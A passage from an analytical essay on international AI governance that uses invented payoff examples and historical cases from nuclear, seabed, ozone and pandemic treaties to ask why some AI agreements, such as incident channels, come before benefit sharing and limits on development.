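The company pays $370.8 billion, about 12% of its profit and well above the roughly $210 billion that rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. Even a company with a profit of $200 billion would pay only $0.8 billion.

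The expected cost of making the promise early is low, because most companies will never earn enough to owe much. Once a company does, it will have strong reasons to avoid paying. It could move profits into a subsidiary that never signed, or hire better lawyers than the recipients can afford. Its own government might take its side to protect a very large taxpayer. This is Powell's commitment problem applied to a company instead of a state.

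Clare and colleagues mention another option, an international fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. A company would find it harder to cut off the fund, since it would have to stop paying its other shareholders too. But someone has to pay for the shares first, and a company may reinvest all its profits for years instead of paying dividends.

Neither scheme determines who should receive the money. Under a promise to benefit "humanity", Coria still faces the same dispute over fair shares, although there is now a real sum to divide.

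### Deals for friends

The Windfall Clause and a UN fund would both share the benefits by a general rule. A government can also choose whom to help. Suppose Arland has 100 units of computing time to give away, and three countries want it.

| Country | Share by population | Share in a selective deal |
|---|---|---|
| Coria: poor, 60 million people | 60 | 0 |
| Dovia: middle-income, 30 million people, hosts Arland's naval base | 30 | 50 |
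| Estmar: 10 million people, mines metals for chips | 10 | 50 |

Arland gives away the same amount under a general rule as in a selective deal, but the selective deal gets it a secure base and a supply of metals in return. A selective deal also takes less negotiation, because Arland needs only one partner at a time. A general rule requires every country to accept a formula, and Estmar will object to one based on population. We should therefore expect selective deals to come first.

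American policy is moving in this direction. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Britain, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting the technology and supply chains behind AI. According to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), they will set up working groups on subjects including AI adoption. The article mentions no gift of chips or money, but membership may help a country when it next asks Washington for something. Washington had already relaxed its curbs on AI chips for the UAE "following support in Iran conflict", according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

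It is debatable whether this counts as benefit sharing, because the UAE still has to buy the chips and the United States gave up only a restriction it had imposed itself. Friendly relations with the United States don't guarantee favourable treatment. Singapore also signed in San Francisco, but in the same month the Commerce Department added licence requirements for chips going there.

China's approach is more open, since any country may apply to join WAICO, but its members are not representative of the world. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29. Some states deal with more than one camp. Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO, and their leaders also signed the Call for Control.

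*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes sharing of this kind as a contest for influence that could leave poorer countries more dependent on one power or the other. It suggests that a country with a large market, such as India, could demand better terms and perhaps set an example for others. Competition might also help smaller countries, if Besk makes Coria an offer because Arland didn't. But a country that neither power needs could get nothing, and it may well be among the poorest.

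### The case for sharing, and the people who would pay

The fairness argument is that AI companies train on data from everywhere and everyone is exposed to the risks, while the profits go to a few places. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum asks governments to apply a principle from climate law, "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, all countries have duties, but those that are richer or did more to cause a problem have larger ones.

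There are also selfish reasons to share. Arland's companies may find new customers in Coria once its people have electricity and phones. A government that gains from AI may also be more willing to support rules on it. Partly for this reason, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed a single framework that links the rules to fair access.

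Finance ministers in rich countries can reply that companies are spreading AI anyway. Clare and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling quickly. This objection is strong for chatbots but weak for electricity, fast connections and training, which AI companies have little reason to provide in a village without paying customers. But if Coria lacks these, the ministers may ask why the country needs a special AI fund when ordinary aid could pay for the power line.

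In AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), business groups agreed that access to technology is not enough. They said companies were already investing and forming partnerships, and asked governments for supportive policies. They were presumably thinking of investment more than a levy on profits.

Security officials worry that shared models and chips could end up with a hostile army or a terrorist group. Spreading chips more widely could also slow frontier research, and so delay medicines that would have helped Coria too. These objections apply much less to money, training and tools for detecting epidemics. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend that governments start now with basic digital infrastructure and useful applications, and leave the more ambitious schemes for further talks.

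Even governments that accept the case for sharing would prefer somebody else to pay. Suppose a fund for countries like Coria costs 10 a year and brings Arland and Besk 6 each, through trade and fewer epidemics. If each pays half, both come out 1 ahead. If only Arland pays its half, the smaller fund brings each of them 3, so Arland loses 2 while Besk gains 3 without paying. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the givers, and Coria can do little about it. Besk's missing payment would at least show up in the fund's accounts within a year, so it would be far easier to catch than a secret training run. Arland and Besk would still have to agree on a fair split, and the one with the smaller AI industry is likely to object to paying half.

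## Separate deals or one package

Besk might agree to pay half of the fund if Arland made a concession on another subject, such as tariffs. Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. Such a concession can make an unattractive deal acceptable, but linkage can also delay a deal that both sides would otherwise have signed immediately.

### What a link can add or destroy

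Suppose the United States and China are discussing a deal on AI safety, and China also wants access to advanced American chips. The yearly values in this example are invented.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety deal alone | 4 | 2 |
| Chip access alone | −3 | 5 |
| Both together | 1 | 7 |
| Both together, and China pays 4 | 5 | 3 |

If the two governments negotiate each subject separately, they sign the safety deal and the United States refuses to sell the chips. China would gain much more from the package, so it has a reason to say it won't sign the safety deal without the chips. The package is still worth 1 to the United States, so Washington can't dismiss the demand as worse than no deal. The two sides then have a distributive dispute over whether to link the subjects.

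On Fearon's assumptions, with a 5% discount rate and no other loss from delay, that dispute would hold up a safety deal for about 27 years on average, even if both governments wanted the deal at the start.

A side payment from China to the United States could end the standoff, because chip access is worth 5 to China and lowers the United States' payoff by only 3. If the payment is worth between 3 and 5, both countries prefer the package to the safety deal alone. China could offer money or something else, such as a steadier supply of rare earths.

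If the United States loses 6 by granting chip access, no payment would satisfy both sides, since the United States would need more than 6 and China would offer less than 5. Without a payment, the package would leave the United States at −2, so if China knew this, it would drop its demand and sign the safety deal. But China can't observe the American loss directly, and American negotiators have a reason to claim that it is 6 even if it is 3, so China may hold out to find out whether they are bluffing.

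Linkage is most useful when neither deal could succeed by itself. Suppose the safety deal were instead a strict limit on training new models, worth 8 to the United States and −2 to China. China would refuse the limit by itself, and the United States would still refuse to sell the chips by themselves. Together, the two deals are worth 5 to the United States and 3 to China, so both countries would gain from a package, but negotiators who insisted on separate deals would reach no agreement.

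### Chips and safety in Geneva

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (The Economist, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks, who said that America sent senior security officials and technical experts. They said China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its export controls on advanced chips. If so, China made progress on safety, the easier subject, depend on export controls, the harder one.

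The accounts agree that China raised the export controls, but the claim that it made lifting them a condition for discussing safety rests on anonymous sources. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Chinese delegates wanted the controls lifted and that the two sides had expected different conversations. Participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side quickly turned to export controls, which doesn't mean it refused to discuss anything else. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that its delegation had objected firmly to American restrictions and that the two sides had exchanged views on the risks of AI and how to govern it. It mentioned no precondition, though a ministry would be unlikely to publicize a refusal to talk about safety. The Americans, for their part, had a reason to blame China for a disappointing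 meeting.

China's choice of delegates could also explain much of its focus on export controls. Diplomats who handle relations with North America can complain about export controls without preparation, but they would struggle to discuss how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The delegation may have lacked the experts to discuss testing, or China may have sent diplomats because it meant to talk about chips.

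If China set such a condition, it did not last. Six months later, Xi joined Biden in the pledge on nuclear weapons while the chip controls were still in force. In September 2026, officials discussed an incident alert system without discussing chip controls, and the two governments announced the channel within a week. Both commitments required little of China, so it gave up little by accepting them without relief from the chip controls. China may also have come to value safety more. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. In the example, if the safety deal becomes worth 4 to China instead of 2, China loses twice as much each year by holding out for chips.

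Singer wants Washington to keep rejecting any trade of chips for safety, as it did in 2024, and to hold narrow talks on how to test models for extreme risks. He considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. His position makes most sense if the United States would lose closer to 6 than to 3 by allowing chip access. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has argued, according to The Wire China, that the chip controls have failed and that the United States and China should negotiate a safety agreement. If he is right, Washington would lose little by lifting the controls, but China would also gain little, so it would be unlikely to concede anything large in return.

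Beijing's behaviour gives this doubt some support. The published terms for H200 sales in January 2026 included no Chinese commitment on AI safety, yet China still held up large-scale imports of the chips. It evidently valued access to the H200 less than its demands in Geneva suggested. It might concede more for Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment, but supplying those would also be a bigger concession for the United States.

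The US government has not decided what chip access is worth to it either. Fudan University describes US messages on chips around the Beijing summit of May 2026 as inconsistent, and attributes this to a conflict between keeping America's technological lead and keeping its access to foreign markets. Until the government decides how much it would give up by granting chip access, it will find it hard to say what it wants in return.

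### Technology in return for restraint

A leading state could also offer its rival knowledge in exchange for restraint. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models a race between a leader and a laggard, in which each benefits from its own new technology but the risks fall on both. The laggard stays out of one line of research, and in return the leader shares discoveries from other lines. No court enforces the pact. It holds because the laggard could start racing again if the leader stopped sharing, and the leader could stop sharing if the laggard raced.

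Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. An invented example with two states, Arland and Besk, is much simpler than their model but shows why. The first state to build a very powerful AI system gains 100. If Besk races, it also gains 10 from discoveries along the way, after paying for its research, and Arland loses 5 from Besk's accidents. When Arland shares technology, it loses 4 for every 5 that Besk gains. It can share technology worth up to 40 to Besk without handing over the powerful system.

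| Arland's lead | Besk's chance of winning a race | Least that Besk would accept | Most that Arland would share | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 45% | 55 | 40 | No |
| Eight months | 25% | 35 | 37.5 | Yes |
| Three years | 3% | 13 | 10 | No |

When Arland leads by two months, Besk has such a good chance of winning that Arland can't offer it enough to stop. When Arland leads by three years, Besk's racing lowers Arland's expected gains by only 8, with 3 from a 3% risk of losing the prize and 5 from accidents. Arland will therefore give up no more than 8 in a deal. The technology it would share at that limit is worth 10 to Besk, which is less than Besk expects from continuing to race. A deal is possible when Arland leads by eight months, because the threat from Besk is large enough for Arland to make an offer that Besk prefers to racing.

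Higher stakes can make a deal possible here. If the prize were worth 20 instead of 100, Arland and Besk would not reach a deal at any of these gaps, because Arland would not fear Besk enough to share as much as a deal requires.

The same example shows why sharing technology can work where paying money fails. Cash payments face Powell's commitment problem, because Besk's technology stays the same while Arland's improves, and Arland can eventually stop paying without fearing that Besk will race. But if Arland hands over each discovery eight months after making it, Besk stays eight months behind and can still threaten to race. This arrangement stops working once Arland has the powerful system, so by then Besk has to have received enough to compensate it for giving up the race.

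Choosing what to share would be difficult with AI. A formula for a malaria drug would not keep Besk in the race, so Arland could later stop sharing without fear. Better training methods would keep Besk's threat credible, but Besk could use them to build the system it had promised not to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* raises the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for AI, but under that treaty the line between a power station and a bomb was at least fairly recognisable.

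Arland also can't bargain with what Besk already gets without a deal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which also models a leader and a follower, includes the spread of technical knowledge from the leader to the follower. The more Chinese laboratories learn from American ones without permission, the less the United States has to offer. Safety research is an exception, because Arland may want Besk to use it even if Besk gives nothing in return. The paper also considers an agreement that commits the follower to the leader's safety research.

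China might reject such a pact however generous it was. Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a country that has more advanced technology. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have left officials wary of deals that could lock the country into second place. A promise to keep China exactly eight months behind would be hard to present as anything other than such a deal.

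### When neither side can see everything

According to Stafford and Trager, neither party to a technology-sharing bargain needs to monitor the other perfectly. Suppose Besk has joined the pact, still expects technology worth 35, and could spend 6 on a small secret laboratory with a 10% chance of winning the prize of 100. Arland has a 40% chance of finding the laboratory early and ending the pact. By cheating, Besk would gain 10 on average but lose 20, made up of the 6 it spends on the laboratory and 14 in technology it can expect to lose. Besk would therefore comply, even though Arland has a 60% chance of not finding the laboratory early. If the laboratory had a 25% chance of winning, though, the average gain would be 25 and Besk would cheat.

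Besk can't see inside Arland's laboratories either, and Arland might hide its best discoveries. A delivery schedule would help, because if Arland owes Besk a useful advance every six months, Besk can check whether it arrived without knowing what else Arland has found.

Two papers from 2026 on competing AI companies show that restraint is harder when monitoring is poor and nobody pays companies for it. In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two companies profits from improving its technology, but a disaster would wipe out both companies' profits. If monitoring is very noisy, a company that stops can't expect its rival to notice and stop in time, so both may race until disaster comes. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a company that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may wait to find out instead of stopping first. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore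 prevent an early stop, until detection is fast enough to make stopping worthwhile again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) looks at companies that agree to slow down rather than stop. If one company secretly works at full speed for six months while the other keeps to half speed, it gains a three-month lead, which it keeps after the other finds out. The agreement fails if the risk of catastrophe is low enough, no matter how quickly each side detects cheating. It can survive any delay in detection if the risk is high enough, though the companies might still end up racing.

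In both papers, a company that holds back gets little except a lower risk of disaster and the hope that its rival will hold back too. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard also receives technology that it would lose by cheating. A package that links limits on AI to benefits can therefore make up for some weakness in monitoring, which is a reason to negotiate one even if it takes longer.

### Buying agreement with benefits

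*Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that the US government use the gains from AI to obtain commitments from other states. Allies might get monitored access to private frontier models if they take steps at home to stop weaponised AI from spreading. Competitors might get narrow defensive models if they halt certain high-risk development and don't steal American model weights. One aim is to secure the American lead, so that US developers can slow down and do more safety work.

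The essay admits that ordinary benefits may not be enough to persuade China to give up its most advanced AI programme, since the United States could later break the deal. The United States might also have to share power, for instance by giving China a say in how it uses its own most advanced models.

It also suggests ways to make American promises more believable. Washington could build a record now by keeping smaller promises about AI benefits, and it could accept international inspections. It could put valuable assets in escrow with an outside party and lose them if it broke the agreement. The two sides could move in small, reversible steps. China might halt part of its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States stopped keeping its promises.

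Small steps limit what each side can lose at once, but they don't stop losses from adding up. If Besk halts its laboratories for three months at a time, it risks only three months of progress before it can check whether Arland has delivered. But after eight rounds, even if both sides keep their word, Besk will be two years further behind unless Arland's deliveries let it keep pace.

The most serious doubt in the essay is about an extreme form of the commitment problem, in which the leader is so rich, or so safe from nuclear attack, that it could break nearly any promise with little consequence. The essay does not solve this problem, and an escrow account would not help much if the leader could take back what was in it.

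*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses the related danger that adversaries might take extreme preventive action if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat. The United States could try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. If Besk believed this about Arland, it would have less to fear from coming second and might hold back for a smaller payment. Arland would have to convince Besk before growing strong enough to abandon its restraint.

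### Whether an early deal helps the next one

Signing the easy deal first can make the hard one impossible. Suppose a hotline is worth 1 to the United States and 4 to China, while a limit on training is worth 5 to the United States and −3 to China. As a package, they are worth 6 to the United States and 1 to China, so both sign. If they sign the hotline deal first, China refuses the limit, because it would lose 3 and the United States can no longer offer the hotline in exchange.

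Each year the two countries wait for the package, they also lose the 5 they would together gain from the hotline. An early deal may make later ones easier to reach. If officials who have worked together on the hotline find a way to inspect data centres without exposing company secrets, China might lose only 1 from the limit instead of 3. The United States could then win China's agreement with a modest side payment.

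American and Soviet negotiators tried both approaches. In 1970 the Soviet Union wanted a separate treaty on defences against missiles. The Americans feared that this would leave the Soviet Union free to build more missiles, and insisted on limiting missiles too. The deadlock lasted until May 1971. The two sides then signed an easier agreement on nuclear accidents without waiting to settle the harder subjects, and in 1972 they signed agreements on defences and missiles together.

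At Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev would agree to a deal on medium-range missiles only if President Reagan accepted limits on his plan for a space-based missile defence. Reagan refused, much like the United States in the example where chip access leaves it 6 worse off. Gorbachev dropped the condition in February 1987, and the two leaders signed a treaty on medium-range missiles that December. The treaty let inspectors visit missile sites, and the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons built on that inspection system. The early deal probably helped the later one, although rapid changes in Soviet policy also contributed.

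A January 2026 Quincy Institute brief describes such agreements between the superpowers as generally narrow but robustly verified, so each side could trust that the other was complying. But the AI incident channel gives Washington and Beijing almost nothing to verify yet. They could start with something small, such as regular test calls and a joint review of a made-up incident.

Contacts don't always produce trust. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, found that the United States shared complex nuclear safety and security technology with Russia from 1994 to 2007, but withheld it from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003. His findings suggest that sharing depends on the process of giving assistance and the features of the technology, as well as on motives. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories held some exchanges in the 1990s,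 but these ended after accusations in Washington that China had stolen weapons secrets. Officials who propose joint work on AI safety could face the same suspicion.

A government can also suspend a deal after signing it because of an unrelated dispute. American diplomats complained to The Economist that China ended climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The two governments resumed the talks later that year. If China or the United States suspended the incident channel in the same way, it would be unavailable during a crisis, when an unexplained cyberattack would be most dangerous. A written promise to keep the channel open during other disputes would help, though nothing could force either government to honour it.

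The record on AI is too short to show which effect is stronger. After announcing the channel in September 2026, Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI in November, as we would expect if early deals help, but they produced no text. Washington may also have asked for too little in return for the channel, since the DigiChina contributor's account suggests that China needed it more. This was a loss only if China would have accepted something harder in return, and nothing it has said about limits on development suggests that it would have.

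Giving away too much too early is a greater danger with chips than with a hotline, because either government can stop answering a hotline but Washington can't take back chips from a Chinese data centre. If Washington ever trades chips for safety commitments, it would be wise to deliver the chips in batches, each after China has carried out part of its side of the deal.

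## Does distribution explain the order? The argument tested in other fields

The AI record is too short to show whether disputes over gains decide which agreements come first. Governments have negotiated over nuclear energy, the seabed, the ozone layer and pandemics for decades, so those fields offer a better test. For the test to work, the argument has to be stated precisely enough that evidence from those fields could contradict it.

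### What the argument claims

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments agree sooner when the possible deals differ little in who gains, compared with what each government would gain from having any deal at all.
2. The possible deals on incident notification and misuse controls differ little in who gains.
3. The possible deals on benefit sharing and risk sharing differ a lot.
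4. Governments therefore agree on notification and misuse controls first.

It also assumes that governments want some deal of each kind and could enforce it.

The link between similar deals and quick agreement comes from Fearon's model of states holding out for better terms. That link would look doubtful if governments often settled very lopsided disputes within months, or spent years on terms that neither side cared much about.

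The claim about notification and misuse would be wrong if governments regularly refused to join warning systems because joining would reveal more about them than about their rivals. It is probably already wrong for strict limits on releasing model weights, a misuse control that would hurt Chinese developers far more than American ones.

The claim about sharing fails when one government decides what to give and the others willingly accept it. China, for example, did not have to negotiate its offer of 5,000 AI training places.

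### Two other explanations

Early agreements may come early because they require little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make the best-known argument about such shallow agreements in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were answering scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, and had concluded that punishment hardly matters. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who finds no more wrong notes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music, and states can likewise choose treaties that they have little reason to break.

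A deeper agreement gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs a heavier punishment. In the paper's example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Threatening two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even threatening to retaliate forever sustains a cut of only about 37%.

American arms control with the Soviet Union fits this fairly well. The interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building, and allowed more missiles on submarines. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The later treaties on medium-range and long-range missiles went much further. Downs and colleagues doubt that these were as deep as they look, because their depth depends on what a Soviet system that soon disappeared would have built without them.

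They also describe a rule that became effective once enforcement improved. Until 1978 oil tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit of oil into the sea. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. A day's detention cost a ship's operator about $20,000, and almost every owner complied. If this account applies to AI, the US-China incident channel came early because neither government has to change much, and limits on development will have to wait until compliance is as easy to inspect as it was for ballast tanks.

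A shock may also decide the timing, as Chernobyl did for the notification convention, by making the lack of an agreement look more harmful.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Compensating the losers revives a stalled deal, even if the deal requires as much as before | The deal stays stalled after the losers get what they asked for |
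| Depth | Undemanding deals come early, even if one side gains far more than the other | Governments argue for years over a deal that would change little |
| Shock | Deals follow soon after accidents, whatever their subject, and seldom come without one | Accidents lead to nothing, or deals come in quiet years |

AI itself is a poor place to separate depth from distribution, because the two explanations usually predict the same order.

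| | The possible deals differ little in who gains | The possible deals differ a lot in who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Requires little change | Early on both explanations | Late if distribution matters more, early if depth does |
| Requires a lot of change | Early if distribution matters more, late if depth does | Late on both explanations |

An incident channel belongs in the top left cell, and limits on training belong in the bottom right. The other two cells would be more informative. Choosing which country hosts a new AI organisation requires little change, but only one country can be chosen. Two rivals with identical arsenals could agree to scrap half of them, which would be a big change but would give neither an advantage over the other.

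The explanations can also overlap within a single agreement. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, notes that when a demanding deal would hurt one side, states more often weaken it than compensate the loser. A vague text may therefore result from a distributive dispute.

In his model, states avoid compensation because it rewards lying. A deep deal can leave one state dependent on the other and open to worse terms later, and only that state knows how dependent it would become. A state that faces no such danger will still claim that it does, either to collect a payment or to avoid making one. So the parties often settle for a shallow deal, even if a deep one would have produced more than enough gains to compensate the loser. A government that wants advanced chips in return for limits on AI would have the same reason to exaggerate the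 harm those limits would do to it.

Fearon suggests looking at what leaders do. If only the fear of cheating keeps them from a deep agreement that would benefit everyone, they should be unhappy about that and working on better monitoring. If they could already monitor a deal but keep arguing about its terms, they are probably disputing how to divide the gains.

### Nuclear energy: reactors before limits

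Governments tried limits first. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs before the controls began, and the talks failed.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower offered benefits instead, proposing that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. Congress relaxed American secrecy laws in 1954, and in June 1955 Turkey signed the first agreement to receive help. The early agreements covered small research reactors. The United States would lease a country up to 6 kg of uranium-235, in fuel too weakly enriched for a practical bomb. The IAEA came into existence in July 1957 to spread nuclear technology and check that countries did not use its help for weapons.

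Limits on who could have the bomb took another decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons and required all other members to do without them and accept inspections. In return, it promised those members access to peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament.

The general convention on reporting reactor accidents came last, in 1986. The argument from distribution predicts that notification comes first and benefits come late, so it gets the order in this field almost backwards. A reporting rule for reactors would have required little and given nobody much advantage, yet governments had no binding one for almost thirty years after they founded the IAEA. Only the shock explanation accounts for that delay.

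The early benefits came easily because the United States was willing to pay and could choose the terms. It dealt with one country at a time and gained customers, influence and a propaganda success against Moscow. The depth of the agreements explains this at least as well, because a small reactor was a modest gift.

Both explanations predict that the limits would come late, because they were demanding and unequal. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, probably sped up the talks. The terms also caused a dispute over distribution. Italy was among the countries that objected to giving up nuclear weapons permanently, and the negotiators settled on an initial term of 25 years. Bearce and colleagues found that agreements with an end date take less time to negotiate, so this concession may have helped. India never signed, because it regarded the treaty as discriminatory.

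India's case also showed the danger of sharing benefits before agreeing on limits. Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, in return for promises of peaceful use. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. The apparent benefit sharing turned out to be power sharing, and the two countries could not take the plutonium back.

### The seabed: a dispute over who would profit

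In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that countries treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. Companies hoped to collect potato-sized lumps of metal ore from the ocean floor. They wanted secure rights to their mining sites, while developing countries wanted a share of the revenue and the technology.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which also covers navigation and fishing, took nine years to negotiate. In April 1982, 130 states voted for it, 17 abstained and four voted against, including the United States. President Reagan refused to sign because of the rules on mining. In 1994 governments rewrote most of the terms he had objected to.

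| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Mining companies have to sell it on commercial terms to the Enterprise, an international mining company | No obligation to sell |
| Production | A ceiling, to protect countries that mine the same metals on land | No ceiling |
| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states have to help pay for it | Joint ventures, with no obligation on states to pay |
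| Annual fee for each mining contract | $1 million until production starts | Removed, with a new fee to be set later |
| American seat on the governing council | Not guaranteed | In effect guaranteed |

The seabed case is strong evidence that disputes over gains matter. Nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially in 1982, so no company had to stop existing operations. Problems with monitoring did not delay the agreement, and better monitoring did not lead to the 1994 rewrite. Governments mainly disagreed about who would profit from an industry that did not exist yet, much as they now disagree about the future gains from AI.

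Depth still mattered, because mining companies had not planned to share their technology. The 1994 agreement removed most of the demanding terms rather than compensating the companies for them, which fits what Urpelainen describes.

By then metal prices had fallen, so there was less to argue about. The sixtieth country had ratified the convention in November 1993, which meant it would take effect a year later with hardly any rich members to pay for its institutions. The developing countries therefore had more to lose by holding out for the old terms.

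The United States and several other industrial countries had passed their own mining laws and preferred these to the 1982 rules. At least one deal on offer was therefore worse for them than no deal, so until the rewrite this was not quite a distributive dispute in the sense used here.

The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention. The new terms satisfied most rich countries but did not overcome opposition in Washington.

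The same convention gave coastal states control of fishing up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Downs and colleagues call such zones a dramatic improvement because they make fishing limits easier to enforce. The zones also gave coastal states far more than landlocked ones, but this caused less delay because coastal states could claim them without waiting for an agreement, and many already had.

### Ozone: limits first, then money

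In the early 1980s governments began negotiating over CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, which scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans at home in 1978, and it and its allies wanted an international ban like it. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which left its factories room to grow. Each side proposed the rule that would cost it least. They could not settle this by March 1985, so the Vienna Convention they signed that month provided for research and information exchange but set no limits on CFCs.

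In September 1987, the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 and gave developing countries an extra ten years. In this field, limits on a dangerous activity came only two and a half years after an agreement to share information.

Downs and colleagues think the ozone agreements came quickly because they required little. They cite research concluding that the Montreal Protocol mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and note that most of the cuts came before ratification. But companies could see the limits coming and may have cut production early because of them, in which case the protocol required more than it appears to. New technology can also make a demanding agreement easier to keep, as Downs and colleagues accept, and companies were developing substitutes for CFCs.

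British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, and the shock may have made governments act faster. It can't have been decisive by itself, since scientists confirmed only after the signing that CFCs were causing the hole.

China and India, with more than a third of the world's population, at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. They used few CFCs but expected to make many more refrigerators, and the protocol had no dedicated fund to pay for substitutes. In June 1990 governments agreed in London to phase out the main CFCs and to create a fund for developing countries' extra costs. It would have $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. The United States had initially opposed the fund, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate talks. China joined the protocol in June 1991 and India a year later.

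This is good evidence that compensation can break a deadlock, because the two countries joined after the rules had become stricter. But they also had a trade reason to join. Members had agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the protocol and planned to restrict products that contained them, so a Chinese manufacturer stood to lose export sales. Nobody can say how much of the result was due to the fund and how much to the trade restrictions.

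The extra ten years for developing countries also bear on the choice between a small club and a global AI agreement. Downs and colleagues suspected that agreements with many members tend to be shallow, but said nobody knew whether states had to choose between breadth and depth. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, used a bargaining model to show that the trade-off comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. For a broad range of problems, it disappears if members can take on different obligations. A global AI agreement could therefore put strict rules on countries with frontier companies and lighter ones on everybody else, if the countries under strict rules accepted the difference.

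### Pandemics: an agreement that nobody can sign yet

Pandemic agreements come closest to the order that people expect for AI. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a country has to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak might become an international emergency. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples abroad because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Countries did not agree on how to share the benefits until 2011, when they decided that companies using the WHO's flu network would provide vaccines, medicines or money in return.

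After Covid-19, governments negotiated on both subjects at once. In 2024 they amended the health regulations at the same annual assembly where they failed to finish a wider Pandemic Agreement. The comparison isn't perfect, because the amended regulations also deal with money. But the same governments, after the same pandemic, first finished the rules that were mainly about reporting and response.

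Countries adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after a three-year process that Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025) call arduous in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*. They left the hardest part for an annex on how countries share dangerous pathogens and who gets the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The resolution published by the WHO (2025) allows countries to sign the agreement only once they have adopted this annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*).

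Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex, and on 22 May the assembly gave them another year (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). By July there were two main proposals. Under the African countries' plan, suppliers of pathogens would keep control of the samples and raw data, and users would accept binding obligations early. The European Union wants to build on existing laboratories and databases, with several ways to get access. It has warned that full obligations from the earliest stages of research could slow the work and burden small companies.

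Both plans include a laboratory network under the WHO, binding contracts and a way to trace each sample. The annex is an unusually clear distributive dispute because both sides have proposed a working system and mainly disagree about who controls access and when companies start to owe something in return. Depth explains well why the main text was adopted before the annex, but it explains the argument over these two versions less well.

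The African countries insist that access and benefits are inseparable. Algeria told the negotiators in November that nobody would trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). If African countries agreed to share pathogens first, they would have less to bargain with when they asked for vaccines. Some negotiators think companies can get the genetic sequences of pathogens anyway, which would give companies and the countries that host them less reason to hurry. Pakistan disagreed, saying that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as getting it quickly, lawfully and traceably.

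After the September round, some delegations told Ramakrishnan that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In Fearon's model, states behave this way when they expect the rules to last a long time.

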